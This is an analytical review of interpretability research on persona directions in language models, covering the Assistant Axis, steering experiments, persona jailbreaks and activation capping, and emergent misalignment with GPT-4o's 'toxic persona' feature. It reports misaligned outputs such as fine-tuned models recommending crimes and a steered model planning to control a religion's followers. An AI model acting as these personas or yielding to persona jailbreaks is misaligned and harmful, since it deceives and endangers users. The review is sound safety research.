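Suppose a toy model has only two numbers per activation, and four roles have these averages: consultant $(5,1)$, analyst $(5,3)$, ghost $(1,1)$ and bard $(1,3)$. The overall average is $(3,2)$. The first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, so PC1 is $(1,0)$ and accounts for 80% of the total variance. The calculation doesn't use any information about which roles are like an assistant, so a researcher has to interpret the direction by looking at which roles fall at each end. If the default assistant averages $(4.9, 2)$, it lies almost at the consultant and analyst end of PC1 and halfway along PC2.

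The results for the three chat models closely resemble the toy example. PC1 runs from roles such as bohemian, trickster, ghost and bard to roles such as evaluator, reviewer, consultant and analyst. Lu and colleagues left the default assistant out of the PCA and projected it onto the components afterwards. With the range of roles on each component scaled to length 1, the assistant was within 0.03 of one end of PC1, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the other nine of the top ten components.

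| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components that hold 70% of the variance between roles | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Components that hold 70% of the variance between traits | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Different models' activations don't share coordinates, so Lu and colleagues could not take the cosine between, for example, Gemma's PC1 and Llama's. Instead, they computed each role's cosine with PC1 in each model and correlated these values between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair. Later components are less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, PC2 runs from collective beings (swarm, hive) to individuals (teenager, amateur), with a correlation of 0.89 between the two models, but Gemma's PC2 runs from informal roles such as chef and bartender to systematic ones such as theorist. For PC3, the correlation between Qwen and Llama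 is 0.56, and Gemma's component is nearly unrelated to either.

The number of components is small partly because averaging over hundreds of answers to the same questions removes most of the variation unrelated to the role. In 18,777 ordinary assistant answers, the components of this space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model could count as minds, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call the evidence for a persona space promising but limited, because it comes from a single study of 275 roles.

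The "somewhat role-playing" vectors also make a PC1 of this kind more likely. They come from answers in which the model still calls itself an AI, so the data vary by construction in how far the model leaves the assistant's character. A second run with 240 traits in place of roles is somewhat reassuring, because each trait vector is a difference between encouraging and discouraging prompts. PC1 in that run separated traits one would expect of an assistant (conscientious, methodical, calm) from traits developers would discourage (flippant, mercurial, bitter).

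Both runs mix character with style, as Chen and colleagues' vectors do. Bards and ghosts speak in ornate prose, so PC1 could largely reflect how literary the writing is, with the assistant at the plain end.

### The axis as a contrast

The Assistant Axis is a separate vector, which Lu and colleagues compute by subtraction:

$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k .$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation over the default assistant's answers, and $r_1,\dots,r_K$ are only the "fully role-playing" vectors. At the middle layer, the axis's cosine with PC1 is above 0.71 in all three models, so PC1 accounts for more than half of the axis's squared length.

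They recommend the subtraction because PC1 may mean something else in another model, as it does in Llama 3.1 70B. In that model, the default assistant isn't at either end of PC1, and the component doesn't clearly pick out assistant-like roles. The subtraction avoids this problem because the default answers are one of its two terms. But the resulting axis is less of a discovery, because a subtraction always gives a vector. The assistant's position at the end of PC1 in three other models was a real finding, since it could have come out otherwise, as it did in Llama 3.1 70B.

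The choice of roles hardly affects the axis. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted it again in Qwen3-32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between their own two independent runs.

Changing the language has a much larger effect. Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts and questions into 30 other languages and compared the axes with the English one. The cosines ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, so sampling noise can't account for most of the gap. The axis was generally closer to English in languages with more text on the web, though Chinese, at 0.62, was an exception. A model did all the translation, and no human checked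 it. If the differences are real, they could come from the pretraining text about assistants in each language or from how much post-training each language received. Yoo and colleagues couldn't test either explanation without the training data.

The subtraction may also cancel features that the assistant shares with the role-played characters, because a chat model is playing all of them. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare three situations in the much smaller Gemma-3-4B-IT: answering as itself, playing an assigned persona (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog), and writing a story about a character. At an early, a middle and a late layer, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the role-played personas, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. Some features that push the model towards assistant-like behaviour stayed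 active during role-play but were absent in stories at the middle and late layers.

Suppose larger models work the same way. Write the default assistant's average activation as $c + d$ and the average role's as $c + r$, where $c$ is whatever they share. Then

$$a = (c + d) - (c + r) = d - r,$$

and the shared part is gone. The axis contains what the assistant drops when it plays someone else. Anything that post-training added to every character the model plays would be missing from it. Evidence that the axis comes from pretraining would then leave the origin of that shared part open, even though it may be a large share of what makes the model an assistant.

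### Steering chat models along the axis

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. The models usually play these roles while still calling themselves AIs. The researchers combined four system prompts for each role with five questions such as "Who are you?" and subtracted the axis from the activations at a middle layer for every token. They used DeepSeek-V3 to judge who seemed to be speaking.

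Under steering, all three models gave up the assistant's identity more often, but they adopted different replacements. Qwen usually claimed to be human. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally answers that it is Qwen, but under steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience. Gemma rarely claimed to be human and preferred nonhuman identities. Llama took on new identities most readily, split evenly between human and nonhuman. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose, and at the extreme Qwen did too. The far end of the axis is an average over hundreds of roles, so it doesn't specify any one character, and the replacement seems to depend on the model.

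Steering towards the assistant made the models harder to jailbreak. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play someone likely to help with a harmful request. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of these prompts produced harmful answers, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Steering reduced the harmful answers significantly, mostly because the models gave harmless advice, not because they refused. For example, a model playing an "eco-extremist" suggested boycotts instead of vandalism.

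The paper reports no runs that steer with random vectors of the same length, so part of the loss of identity could come from disturbing the model in any direction. Disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the jailbreak results, because steering away from the assistant slightly raised the rate of harmful answers and steering towards it lowered the rate.

A model's position on the axis also moderately predicts harmful behaviour without any steering. Lu and colleagues opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and an innocuous question, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The position of the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, explaining 15% to 27% of the variance. Answers near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Farther from that end, the rate depended on the role. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally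 distant from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures distance from the default character, not malice, although the misalignment subspace in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* overlaps with the assistant direction.

Models can also move along the axis without being told to play a role. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, coding and writing help kept them near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness drew them away. The user's latest message predicted where the next answer would fall on the axis ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) far better than it predicted the change from the previous answer (0.10). So a model's position seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said, and the movement seems less gradual than the word "drift" implies.

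Activation capping uses the axis as a safeguard. When an activation's projection onto the axis falls below a set floor, the method raises the projection to that floor. It leaves all other activations unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, it reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks.

### A base model reads the answers

The first base-model experiment used Gemma 2 27B, the only one of the three with a published base version of its own. A base model won't reliably play a role on request, so Lu and colleagues gave Gemma's base model the answers that the instruct model had generated. They recorded its activations as it processed these answers, averaged them by role and ran the PCA again.

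The base model's top three principal components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruct model. The default assistant's answers again fell at one end of the first component. For each role, the base and instruct vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Lu and colleagues conclude that these dimensions are probably already present in base models and come from the pretraining text.

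The figure of 0.99 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Activations usually share a large common part, which PCA removes by subtracting the average. The paper doesn't mention removing it before comparing the role vectors. Suppose two vectors share a common part of length 10, and each also has a part of length 1 that is specific to the role. Even if the role-specific parts are at right angles, and so have nothing in common, the cosine is

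$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 1^2} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99 .$$

Ruling this out would require the cosine between one model's ghost vector and the other model's consultant vector, which the paper doesn't give. The cosines between components don't have this problem.

(The paper's list of the roles at each end of the base model's components is identical to the list it gives elsewhere for the instruct model, so the labels in one table are probably swapped. On either reading, bohemian and bard are at one end of PC1 in both versions and engineer is at the other.)

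A more serious problem is that the text already expresses the personas. The instruct model wrote a ghost's answers in a ghost's voice and a consultant's in a consultant's. Any model that predicts text well has to distinguish the two, because their sentences continue differently. It is also unclear from the paper whether the base model was given the original system prompts, which name the role. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can distinguish these characters in existing text and represents their differences much as the instruct model does, but not that it would produce the same arrangement when writing its own characters, or that the directions influence what it writes.

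However, a chat model and its base model can give different results on the same text. In *The Value Axis* (2026), researchers gave identical tokens to Qwen3-8B and its base version and projected the activations onto a different direction, one for whether the model is on the right track. Across 57,432 user prompts, the chat model's position on that direction varied with properties of the prompt, such as whether it allowed many valid answers. In the base model these trends were flat, which the paper takes as a sign that post-training installed them. Those projections came from the last token of the prompt, before any answer, whereas Gemma's base model had the much easier task of reading whole answers written in character.

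So the high cosines support the fairly modest claim that Gemma's post-training didn't have to create the distinction between assistant-like and bard-like text.

### Base models write under steering

In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the matching base models while those models continued five sentence openings. Three concerned the speaker's purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to", "I exist to") and two concerned traits ("I would describe myself as", "People would say I am"). Each model wrote 400 continuations of each opening at every steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised the continuations in a few words each and then sorted them into broad categories.

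Steering towards the assistant made the speakers more likely to have supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and to describe themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Religious and spiritual purposes became much less common in both models. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's mentioned creativity and curiosity less.

This goes beyond reading the direction, because the direction changes what the base model writes in a way that makes sense. It also avoids the confound in Xu's steering scores, because completing "My job is to" doesn't require following instructions.

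But the direction came from the instruct models. In the toy model of the first section, a direction could change a base model's output even though the base model's own activations never varied along it. Similarly, the base models here have layers that respond to the axis, but their activations might vary along it only after post-training. Anthropic's web summary says the axis was also "extracted" from the base models, with very similar results, but the paper doesn't report this. It reports similar principal components in Gemma's base model when that model processed the instruct model's answers, and experiments that steered two base models with an axis taken from the instruct models.

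Beckmann and Butlin take the steering result as validation that the structure partly predates post-training, but that result alone isn't enough to support the conclusion. Together with the reading experiment, it makes a reasonable case for Gemma, whose base model distinguishes the assistant's text from a bard's and responds sensibly to the direction. For Llama 3.1 70B, steering is the only evidence. PC1 also failed to pick out the assistant in this model, and steering its base version with PC1 gave ambiguous results.

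In Gemma, too, the details depend on the choice of vector. Steering its base model with PC1 led to more professional occupations and fewer mental-health ones than steering with the Assistant Axis. Religious purposes declined with both vectors, so the shift away from spirituality seems more robust than the shift towards therapists specifically.

That pattern fits the worry about style. After "My purpose is to", practical prose often describes a job and elevated prose often describes a calling, so a vector that only made the text plainer might replace some healers with consultants. Yoo and colleagues used a tool that estimates which words a direction makes a model more likely to say, and found signs of both style and content. In the instruct version of Qwen3-32B, the assistant end of the axis favoured words such as "recommendations" and "policies" in most languages, and the other end favoured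 Chinese literary terms. The increase in kindness and helpfulness in the base models is hard to explain by plainness alone. A random vector and a vector for plain versus literary prose would have been useful controls, but the paper includes neither in this experiment.

A more direct test, which Lu and colleagues didn't run, would extract an axis from a base model's own answers. Marks and colleagues recount that before post-training became standard, developers could make a rudimentary assistant by showing a base model sample dialogues, fourteen in one early case, and letting it continue. Researchers could use sample dialogues to prompt a base model to write as an assistant and as various other characters, then extract the axis from its answers. If that axis matched the instruct model's, the result would no longer depend on text or directions borrowed from a post-trained model.

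### What post-training adds

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly inherits from helpful human personas in the base model, and the steering results give this some support. They also claim that post-training then adds associations such as being an AI. The evidence for this is mostly that steered base models wrote as therapists and consultants rather than as AIs, which is what chat models call themselves by default.

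The experiment was poorly suited to finding AI speakers. Openings such as "My job is to" tend to elicit human occupations, and none of the ten categories for purpose covered artificial speakers, so a chatbot would probably have been classed as "other". Lu and colleagues chose the categories after summarising the completions, which suggests that chatbots were uncommon in the completions. Still, a base model could associate helpfulness with AI in a conversation transcript but not show this when completing a sentence about the speaker's job.

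Chatbot text in the pretraining data could explain part of what these two models associate with the axis, as it could for Drake and Eberstadt's base model.

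## A misaligned-persona feature in GPT-4o

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, it gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions and 6% on a set of 48. The rates differ partly because of how the questions were chosen. Betley and colleagues registered the 48 questions in advance but chose the eight afterwards for their interesting answers, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

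Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. The code in the two datasets is nearly identical, but the implied author changes from someone slipping security holes into a stranger's program to someone teaching a class. This difference is the main reason to look for an explanation in the model's character rather than in its knowledge of code.

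In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for a misaligned-persona feature in GPT-4o. They first showed that fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. In eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions and give each a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. For instance, after training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

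The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it doesn't depend on undoing that training. Wang and colleagues also found it when they used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. Wrong answers written by another model could carry traces of a bad character for the fine-tuned model to copy, whereas a reward is only a number. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a simple signal can produce broad misalignment because it draws on a representation the model already has. Some of the retrained models named a new character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

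### Sparse autoencoders

To find that representation, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation $h$ into a small number of parts from a large dictionary of directions $d_1, \dots, d_N$:

$$h \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i d_i, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } z_i \text{ different from zero.}$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, and $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that token. Training adjusts the dictionary and the encoder that computes the strengths so that the sum approximates the original activation. Suppose activations have two numbers each, $b$ is zero, and the dictionary holds $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. With $k=1$, the activation $(3,4)$ is 5 times the third direction. The dictionary can hold three directions in a two-dimensional space because each activation uses only one of them.

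The autoencoder learns its features without texts being labelled as cruel or kind, whereas a difference of means requires such labels. Researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, usually by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

The claim that a feature predates fine-tuning depends on the autoencoder's training data. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on middle-layer residual-stream activations from the GPT-4o base model as it read about 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, with 64 active on each token. They chose pretraining text because they expected the features that govern generalisation to form during pretraining. The training data included no chat-model activations and no misaligned answers. They then applied the autoencoder, unchanged, to the chat version of GPT-4o and to its fine-tunes.

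### Finding the feature

The search had four steps.

1. **Compare.** Wang and colleagues ran 44 of Betley and colleagues' questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and computed how much the average strength of every feature had changed. They averaged the changes over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code.
2. **Rank.** They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases and numbered them by rank.
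3. **Steer.** They added each of the 1,000 directions to the original GPT-4o, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
4. **Adjust.** For each of the 40, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. The ten features that then had the most effect made up the final list.

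Feature 10, which the researchers called "toxic persona", steered GPT-4o towards misalignment most strongly. Most of the next-strongest features relate to sarcasm.

| Feature | Rank by increase on the test questions | Rank by increase on the fine-tuning data | Web text on which it is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 | quotes from morally questionable characters |
| Sarcasm/satire | 31 | 45 | sarcasm in reported speech |
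| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 | sarcastic remarks by fictional characters |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 | long passages of satirical bad advice |

OpenAI's summary of the research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), quotes some of the text that activates the toxic persona feature. In a wartime transcript, a German fighter pilot laughs with a corporal about firing on a crowd in a market square. A schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction plans to trap Harry into marriage, and another character boasts of a foolproof system for seducing women. The paper's own examples fit the label less well. One is a news story about an Australian award for sexist remarks, which quotes offensive people, but its speaker is not a villain.

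In chat data, the feature is strongest on jailbreaks, particularly those that tell the model to become a character without scruples. It separated these from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96 and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUC of 0.93. The second figure is more informative because other jailbreaks can also seek harmful content without changing who is speaking, for example by asking for dangerous information under the pretext of historical research. The feature therefore tracks the unscrupulous character more closely than the harmful request.

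### Turning it up and down

Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o write like a comic-book villain. When asked to design a religion, it proposed one that would give it control over its followers, starting with children. OpenAI notes that the answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly when the direction was added strongly enough to cause misalignment.

Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment. Almost none remained in the model trained on insecure code, but a good deal remained in the one trained on bad legal advice. Some of the legal model's misaligned behaviour must depend on something that steering along this one direction can't offset.

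Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with the general sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. The fine-tuned models showed their own mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature. Training on insecure code, for example, tended to produce talk of control and violations of privacy, while training on bad advice tended to produce more bad advice. The character a fine-tuned model adopts seems to combine several features, and "toxic persona" is a reasonable name for one of them.

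The loss of the model's original assistant character also contributes to misalignment. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, used the same autoencoder to look for features that had weakened. In web documents, the feature that weakened most is strongest on instructional and explanatory prose. In chats, it peaks on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Subtracting it from GPT-4o made the answers abstract and whimsical, much as steering away from the assistant along the Assistant Axis produced mystical prose in other models.

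### How early the feature existed

The evidence clearly shows that the toxic persona direction existed before the narrow fine-tune, the first of the three dates, because the dictionary was finished before Wang and colleagues applied it to any misaligned model. It also shows that the direction existed before post-training, the second date. The base model's activations varied along the direction as it processed web pages (reading), and the same direction changed what the chat model wrote (transfer).

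This is better evidence than Lu and colleagues had for the Assistant Axis, because both the direction and the text predate post-training. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's pretraining data, so chatbot transcripts may have helped form the feature. But Wang and colleagues interpreted it using WebText, a 2019 collection of web pages that predates ChatGPT, so the feature does respond to human writing about human characters.

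Wang and colleagues steered the chat model and its fine-tunes, not the base model, so post-training may have caused the later layers to turn this direction into villainous answers. They also had no checkpoints from partway through pretraining, so they could not test the third date, early in pretraining.

The autoencoder also limits what the search could find, because a dictionary learned from a base model contains only directions along which that model's activations vary. If fine-tuning had created a new direction, the autoencoder would have missed it or represented it as a blend of old ones. The method can therefore show that an existing feature is involved in emergent misalignment, but it can't rule out a new one. The remaining misalignment in the legal-advice model could come from a new direction, but it could equally come from other old features, such as the sarcastic ones.

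### Selected because it changed

One objection is that Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature by looking for what had changed in misaligned models. Among 2.1 million features, some will become more active in every misaligned model, whether or not they have anything to do with the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* distinguishes a pre-existing cause from a "post-hoc descriptor". Wang and colleagues' feature falls between the two, because the direction existed before the misaligned models but they singled it out afterwards.

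The objection does weaken some of the evidence. The feature's rise perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the fine-tuning datasets, but nine of the misaligned models had been used to produce the ranking.

Steering provides stronger evidence that the feature contributes to misalignment. Adding the direction caused misbehavior in a model that had never been trained on the harmful data, which a mere symptom of fine-tuning would not be expected to do. The size of the rise in activation did not determine the outcome either, since nine features rose more than the toxic persona and none of them made the final ten. However, steering was also used to select the features, and the best of 1,000 candidates will tend to look somewhat better than it is. The 960 features that Wang and colleagues discarded after the first round provide a rough control, since they were steered in the same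 way and produced less misalignment.

The search did not favour features that respond to villains, so the feature's behaviour on ordinary text is independent of how it was selected. If the passages that activated it most strongly had been about an unrelated subject, the explanation in terms of character would have been hard to defend.

An experiment in the paper's appendix may be the best reply. Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o, before any fine-tuning, with the toxic persona direction and measured how well it predicted the answers in each fine-tuning dataset. Prediction improved on every dataset of wrong advice and got worse on almost every dataset of correct advice. Fine-tuning on wrong advice trains the model to predict it better, which could explain why the feature gets stronger, along with whatever other behaviour comes with it. The result also fits the persona selection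 model's account of emergent misalignment.

Wang and colleagues first ranked features using questions already known to reveal misalignment. When they repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data alone, the four main persona features still came in the top 100 (second column of ranks in the table). This shows that an auditor could find them without knowing what behaviour to look for. The search still needs a finished misaligned model. Only an extraction made before any such model exists would avoid this requirement.

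### A shared direction in Qwen

Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, reached a similar result in an open model without using an autoencoder. They computed a direction as the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers in a misaligned fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues report that adding this direction to the original instruct model made it misaligned too.

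Removing the direction worked even better. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ablating it at every layer cut the fine-tune's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and ablating it at layer 24 alone cut them to 4%. Ablating the same direction also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two sibling models, which Soligo and colleagues had trained on other data with other LoRA settings. Directions extracted separately from the different fine-tunes had cosine similarities above 0.8 at all but four layers. Raw cosines can mislead, so the successful ablations in the siblings are stronger evidence that the models share something.

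It is less certain what the fine-tunes share, because they all began from the same released model. That model may already have had a misalignment direction for each of them to use, or its weights may have merely made the same new direction the easiest to learn. The steering result favours the first explanation, since the instruct model's later layers already turned the direction into misaligned text, but it isn't conclusive. Soligo and colleagues hypothesise that the direction already mattered in the instruct model, but their evidence about the model before fine-tuning comes only from transferring the direction to it. They also caution that one effective direction doesn't rule out a higher-dimensional representation.

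*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) extends the convergence from directions to attention heads. In three misaligned fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, important heads appeared at recurring locations. Replacing the outputs of five heads in each fine-tune with the corresponding outputs from the original model reduced misaligned answers more than doing the same to control heads in the same layers.

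### How often the effect reproduces

Much of this work assumes that emergent misalignment occurs, which is risky for open models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure and on secure code, with two random seeds each. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure version on 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, met this criterion with both seeds, and three more met it with one.

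The training data made a large difference. Reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models, though the test sentences are about harm and safety, so part of that result is just the behaviour the models were trained on. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found the same contrast. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00, compared with 0.18 for incorrect financial advice. But insecure code did make the models more discriminatory on a separate test.

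Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models ($r = 0.67$ for code), while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between misalignment and size. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation comes mostly from models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion, so the two results may not conflict.

Mixing in ordinary data may be enough to prevent the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three kinds of bad advice. Only one of the six models became significantly misaligned, at 18%. The paper attributes the rarity of misalignment to the chat data included in the training. Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning showed that the fine-tuning method also matters.

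Models trained on insecure code aren't always more misaligned than models trained on educational code, although the explanation in terms of character relies on that difference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found the opposite, with the insecure-code models giving misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational-code models 4.5% to 8.0%.

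OpenAI found that fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code brought a misaligned GPT-4o back to 0% misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports an equally fast recovery in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after fine-tuning on bad financial advice, and the repaired model then seemed to resist a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. In GPT-4o, a repair with correct health advice left the toxic persona feature more active than it had been before the original fine-tune, which suggests that the bad character was suppressed rather than erased.

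None of these failures counts directly against the feature in GPT-4o. A model may represent villains well and still learn to write insecure code without acting like one. Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints show that where misalignment appeared, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task first, which suggests how this could happen. Two of the three models that became misaligned with only one seed were base models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that a model can become broadly misaligned without having gone through post-training.

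## Persona subspaces from reading the same text under two framings

Wang and colleagues could single out the toxic persona feature only after training misaligned models. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Nadaf instead extracted a persona subspace from the released Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and saved it to disk before doing any fine-tuning. Nadaf then removed the subspace while the model trained on bad advice. In a separate experiment, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model, which had never trained on that advice.

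The extraction method also differs from contrastive prompting, where the model writes two sets of answers and any difference in their wording enters the vector. In contrastive teacher forcing, the model reads one fixed answer twice, after two different descriptions of its author. ("Teacher forcing" is the usual term for feeding a model a given text instead of letting it write its own.)

### From one answer to a subspace

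1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt, which asks for a direct and concise answer and describes no speaker.
2. The model reads that answer after a prompt describing "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance". It then reads the same answer after a prompt describing a cautious and helpful writer.
3. A program checks that the answer's tokens are identical in both readings.
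4. At each layer $\ell$, Nadaf averages the residual stream over the answer's tokens and subtracts one reading from the other:

$$\delta_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\text{reckless}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{careful}}.$$

Nadaf repeated this for 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), varying the descriptions of the writer from question to question. Each question gave one difference vector per layer for 24 of the model's 48 layers, so each domain produced $12 \times 24 = 288$ vectors of 5,120 numbers.

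A singular value decomposition then reduced the 288 vectors to four perpendicular directions that account for as much as possible of the vectors' total squared length. This resembles principal component analysis, but it doesn't subtract the average first, so it keeps any difference common to all the vectors. For example, the squared lengths of the difference vectors $(4,1,0)$, $(4,-1,0)$ and $(4,0,0)$ add up to 50, and the direction $(1,0,0)$ accounts for 48 of that. Principal component analysis would subtract the average, $(4,0,0)$, and find only the small variation along the second axis.

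The persona differences have a stable rank of 2.0 to 2.3, depending on the domain. By the usual definition of stable rank, the leading direction therefore accounts for 43% to 50% of their total squared length.

For comparison, Nadaf built style and topic subspaces in the same way. The style prompts contrasted registers, such as formal with casual or terse with florid, and the topic prompts contrasted ways of framing the subject.

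### What identical tokens rule out

Because both readings use the same answer, the vector can't reflect differences in length, punctuation or vocabulary. Kocielnik and colleagues' risk vector included the enthusiasm of "Bring it on!" along with the attitude to risk, but this vector could not have included it.

The prompts still differ in wording and sometimes in length, and the answer's tokens attend to them. Some of the difference in activations may therefore come from the word "reckless" in the prompt rather than from a representation of a reckless person. Nadaf recorded the gap in prompt length but doesn't claim to have matched the prompts in every respect.

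The answer may also fit one prompt better than the other. A chat model's neutral answer to a medical question is usually sensible, so it fits poorly with a prompt that describes the writer as dangerously reckless. The result of the subtraction could reflect this mismatch as well as the description of the writer.

Even a perfect representation of the described writer need not affect what the model does. *Beyond Prompt* (2026), a paper on making language models simulate patients with cognitive impairment, extracts some vectors from the last token of contrasting instructions and others from contrasting answers. It treats the instruction vectors as capturing what the model was told to do and the answer vectors as capturing behaviour. Contrastive teacher forcing takes activations from the same answer under different instructions, so by this division it captures the instruction.

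Moskvoretskii and colleagues, by contrast, use only tokens that the model generates, and keep a sample only if it scores above 50 for both coherence and strength of persona, so their activations come from a model that is already behaving as described. Nadaf's method controls the wording by using the same text under both framings. It therefore lacks that guarantee and relies on the later interventions to show that the subspace affects behaviour.

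### How much the domains share

If a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer have something in common inside the model, the subspaces for medicine and code should overlap. Let the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span two $k$-dimensional subspaces. Their overlap is

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{k}\,\bigl\lVert U_a^{\top}U_b \bigr\rVert_F^2 ,$$

which means taking the cosine between every column of one and every column of the other, squaring these cosines, adding them up and dividing by $k$. The result is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. *LoRA* (2021) used the same measure to compare weight updates, dividing by the smaller dimension when the two subspaces differ in size.

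Take two planes in a space of ten dimensions. One contains the first and second axes, and the other contains the first and third. Of the four cosines, one is 1 and the others are 0, so

$$\Omega = \frac{1^2+0^2+0^2+0^2}{2} = 0.5 .$$

Two random planes in this space have an average overlap of $k/d = 2/10 = 0.2$, because a random unit vector has on average a fifth of its squared length in any given plane. Sharing an axis raises the overlap to 2.5 times the chance level.

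Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional residual stream have an expected overlap of $4/5120 = 0.00078$. The persona subspaces for the four domains had an average overlap of 0.513, about 657 times as much. The six pairs ranged from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545 for finance and sports. Sharing about two of the four dimensions would produce the average overlap, although in practice many directions align partially.

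The factor of 657 exaggerates the result. Random subspaces do not account for the few directions along which real activations vary strongly. These directions also inflate raw cosine similarity. Nadaf's topic subspaces, built from varied subject framings, had an overlap of 0.455 between domains, or about 583 times chance. Most of the persona subspaces' overlap above chance therefore seems to come from something other than persona.

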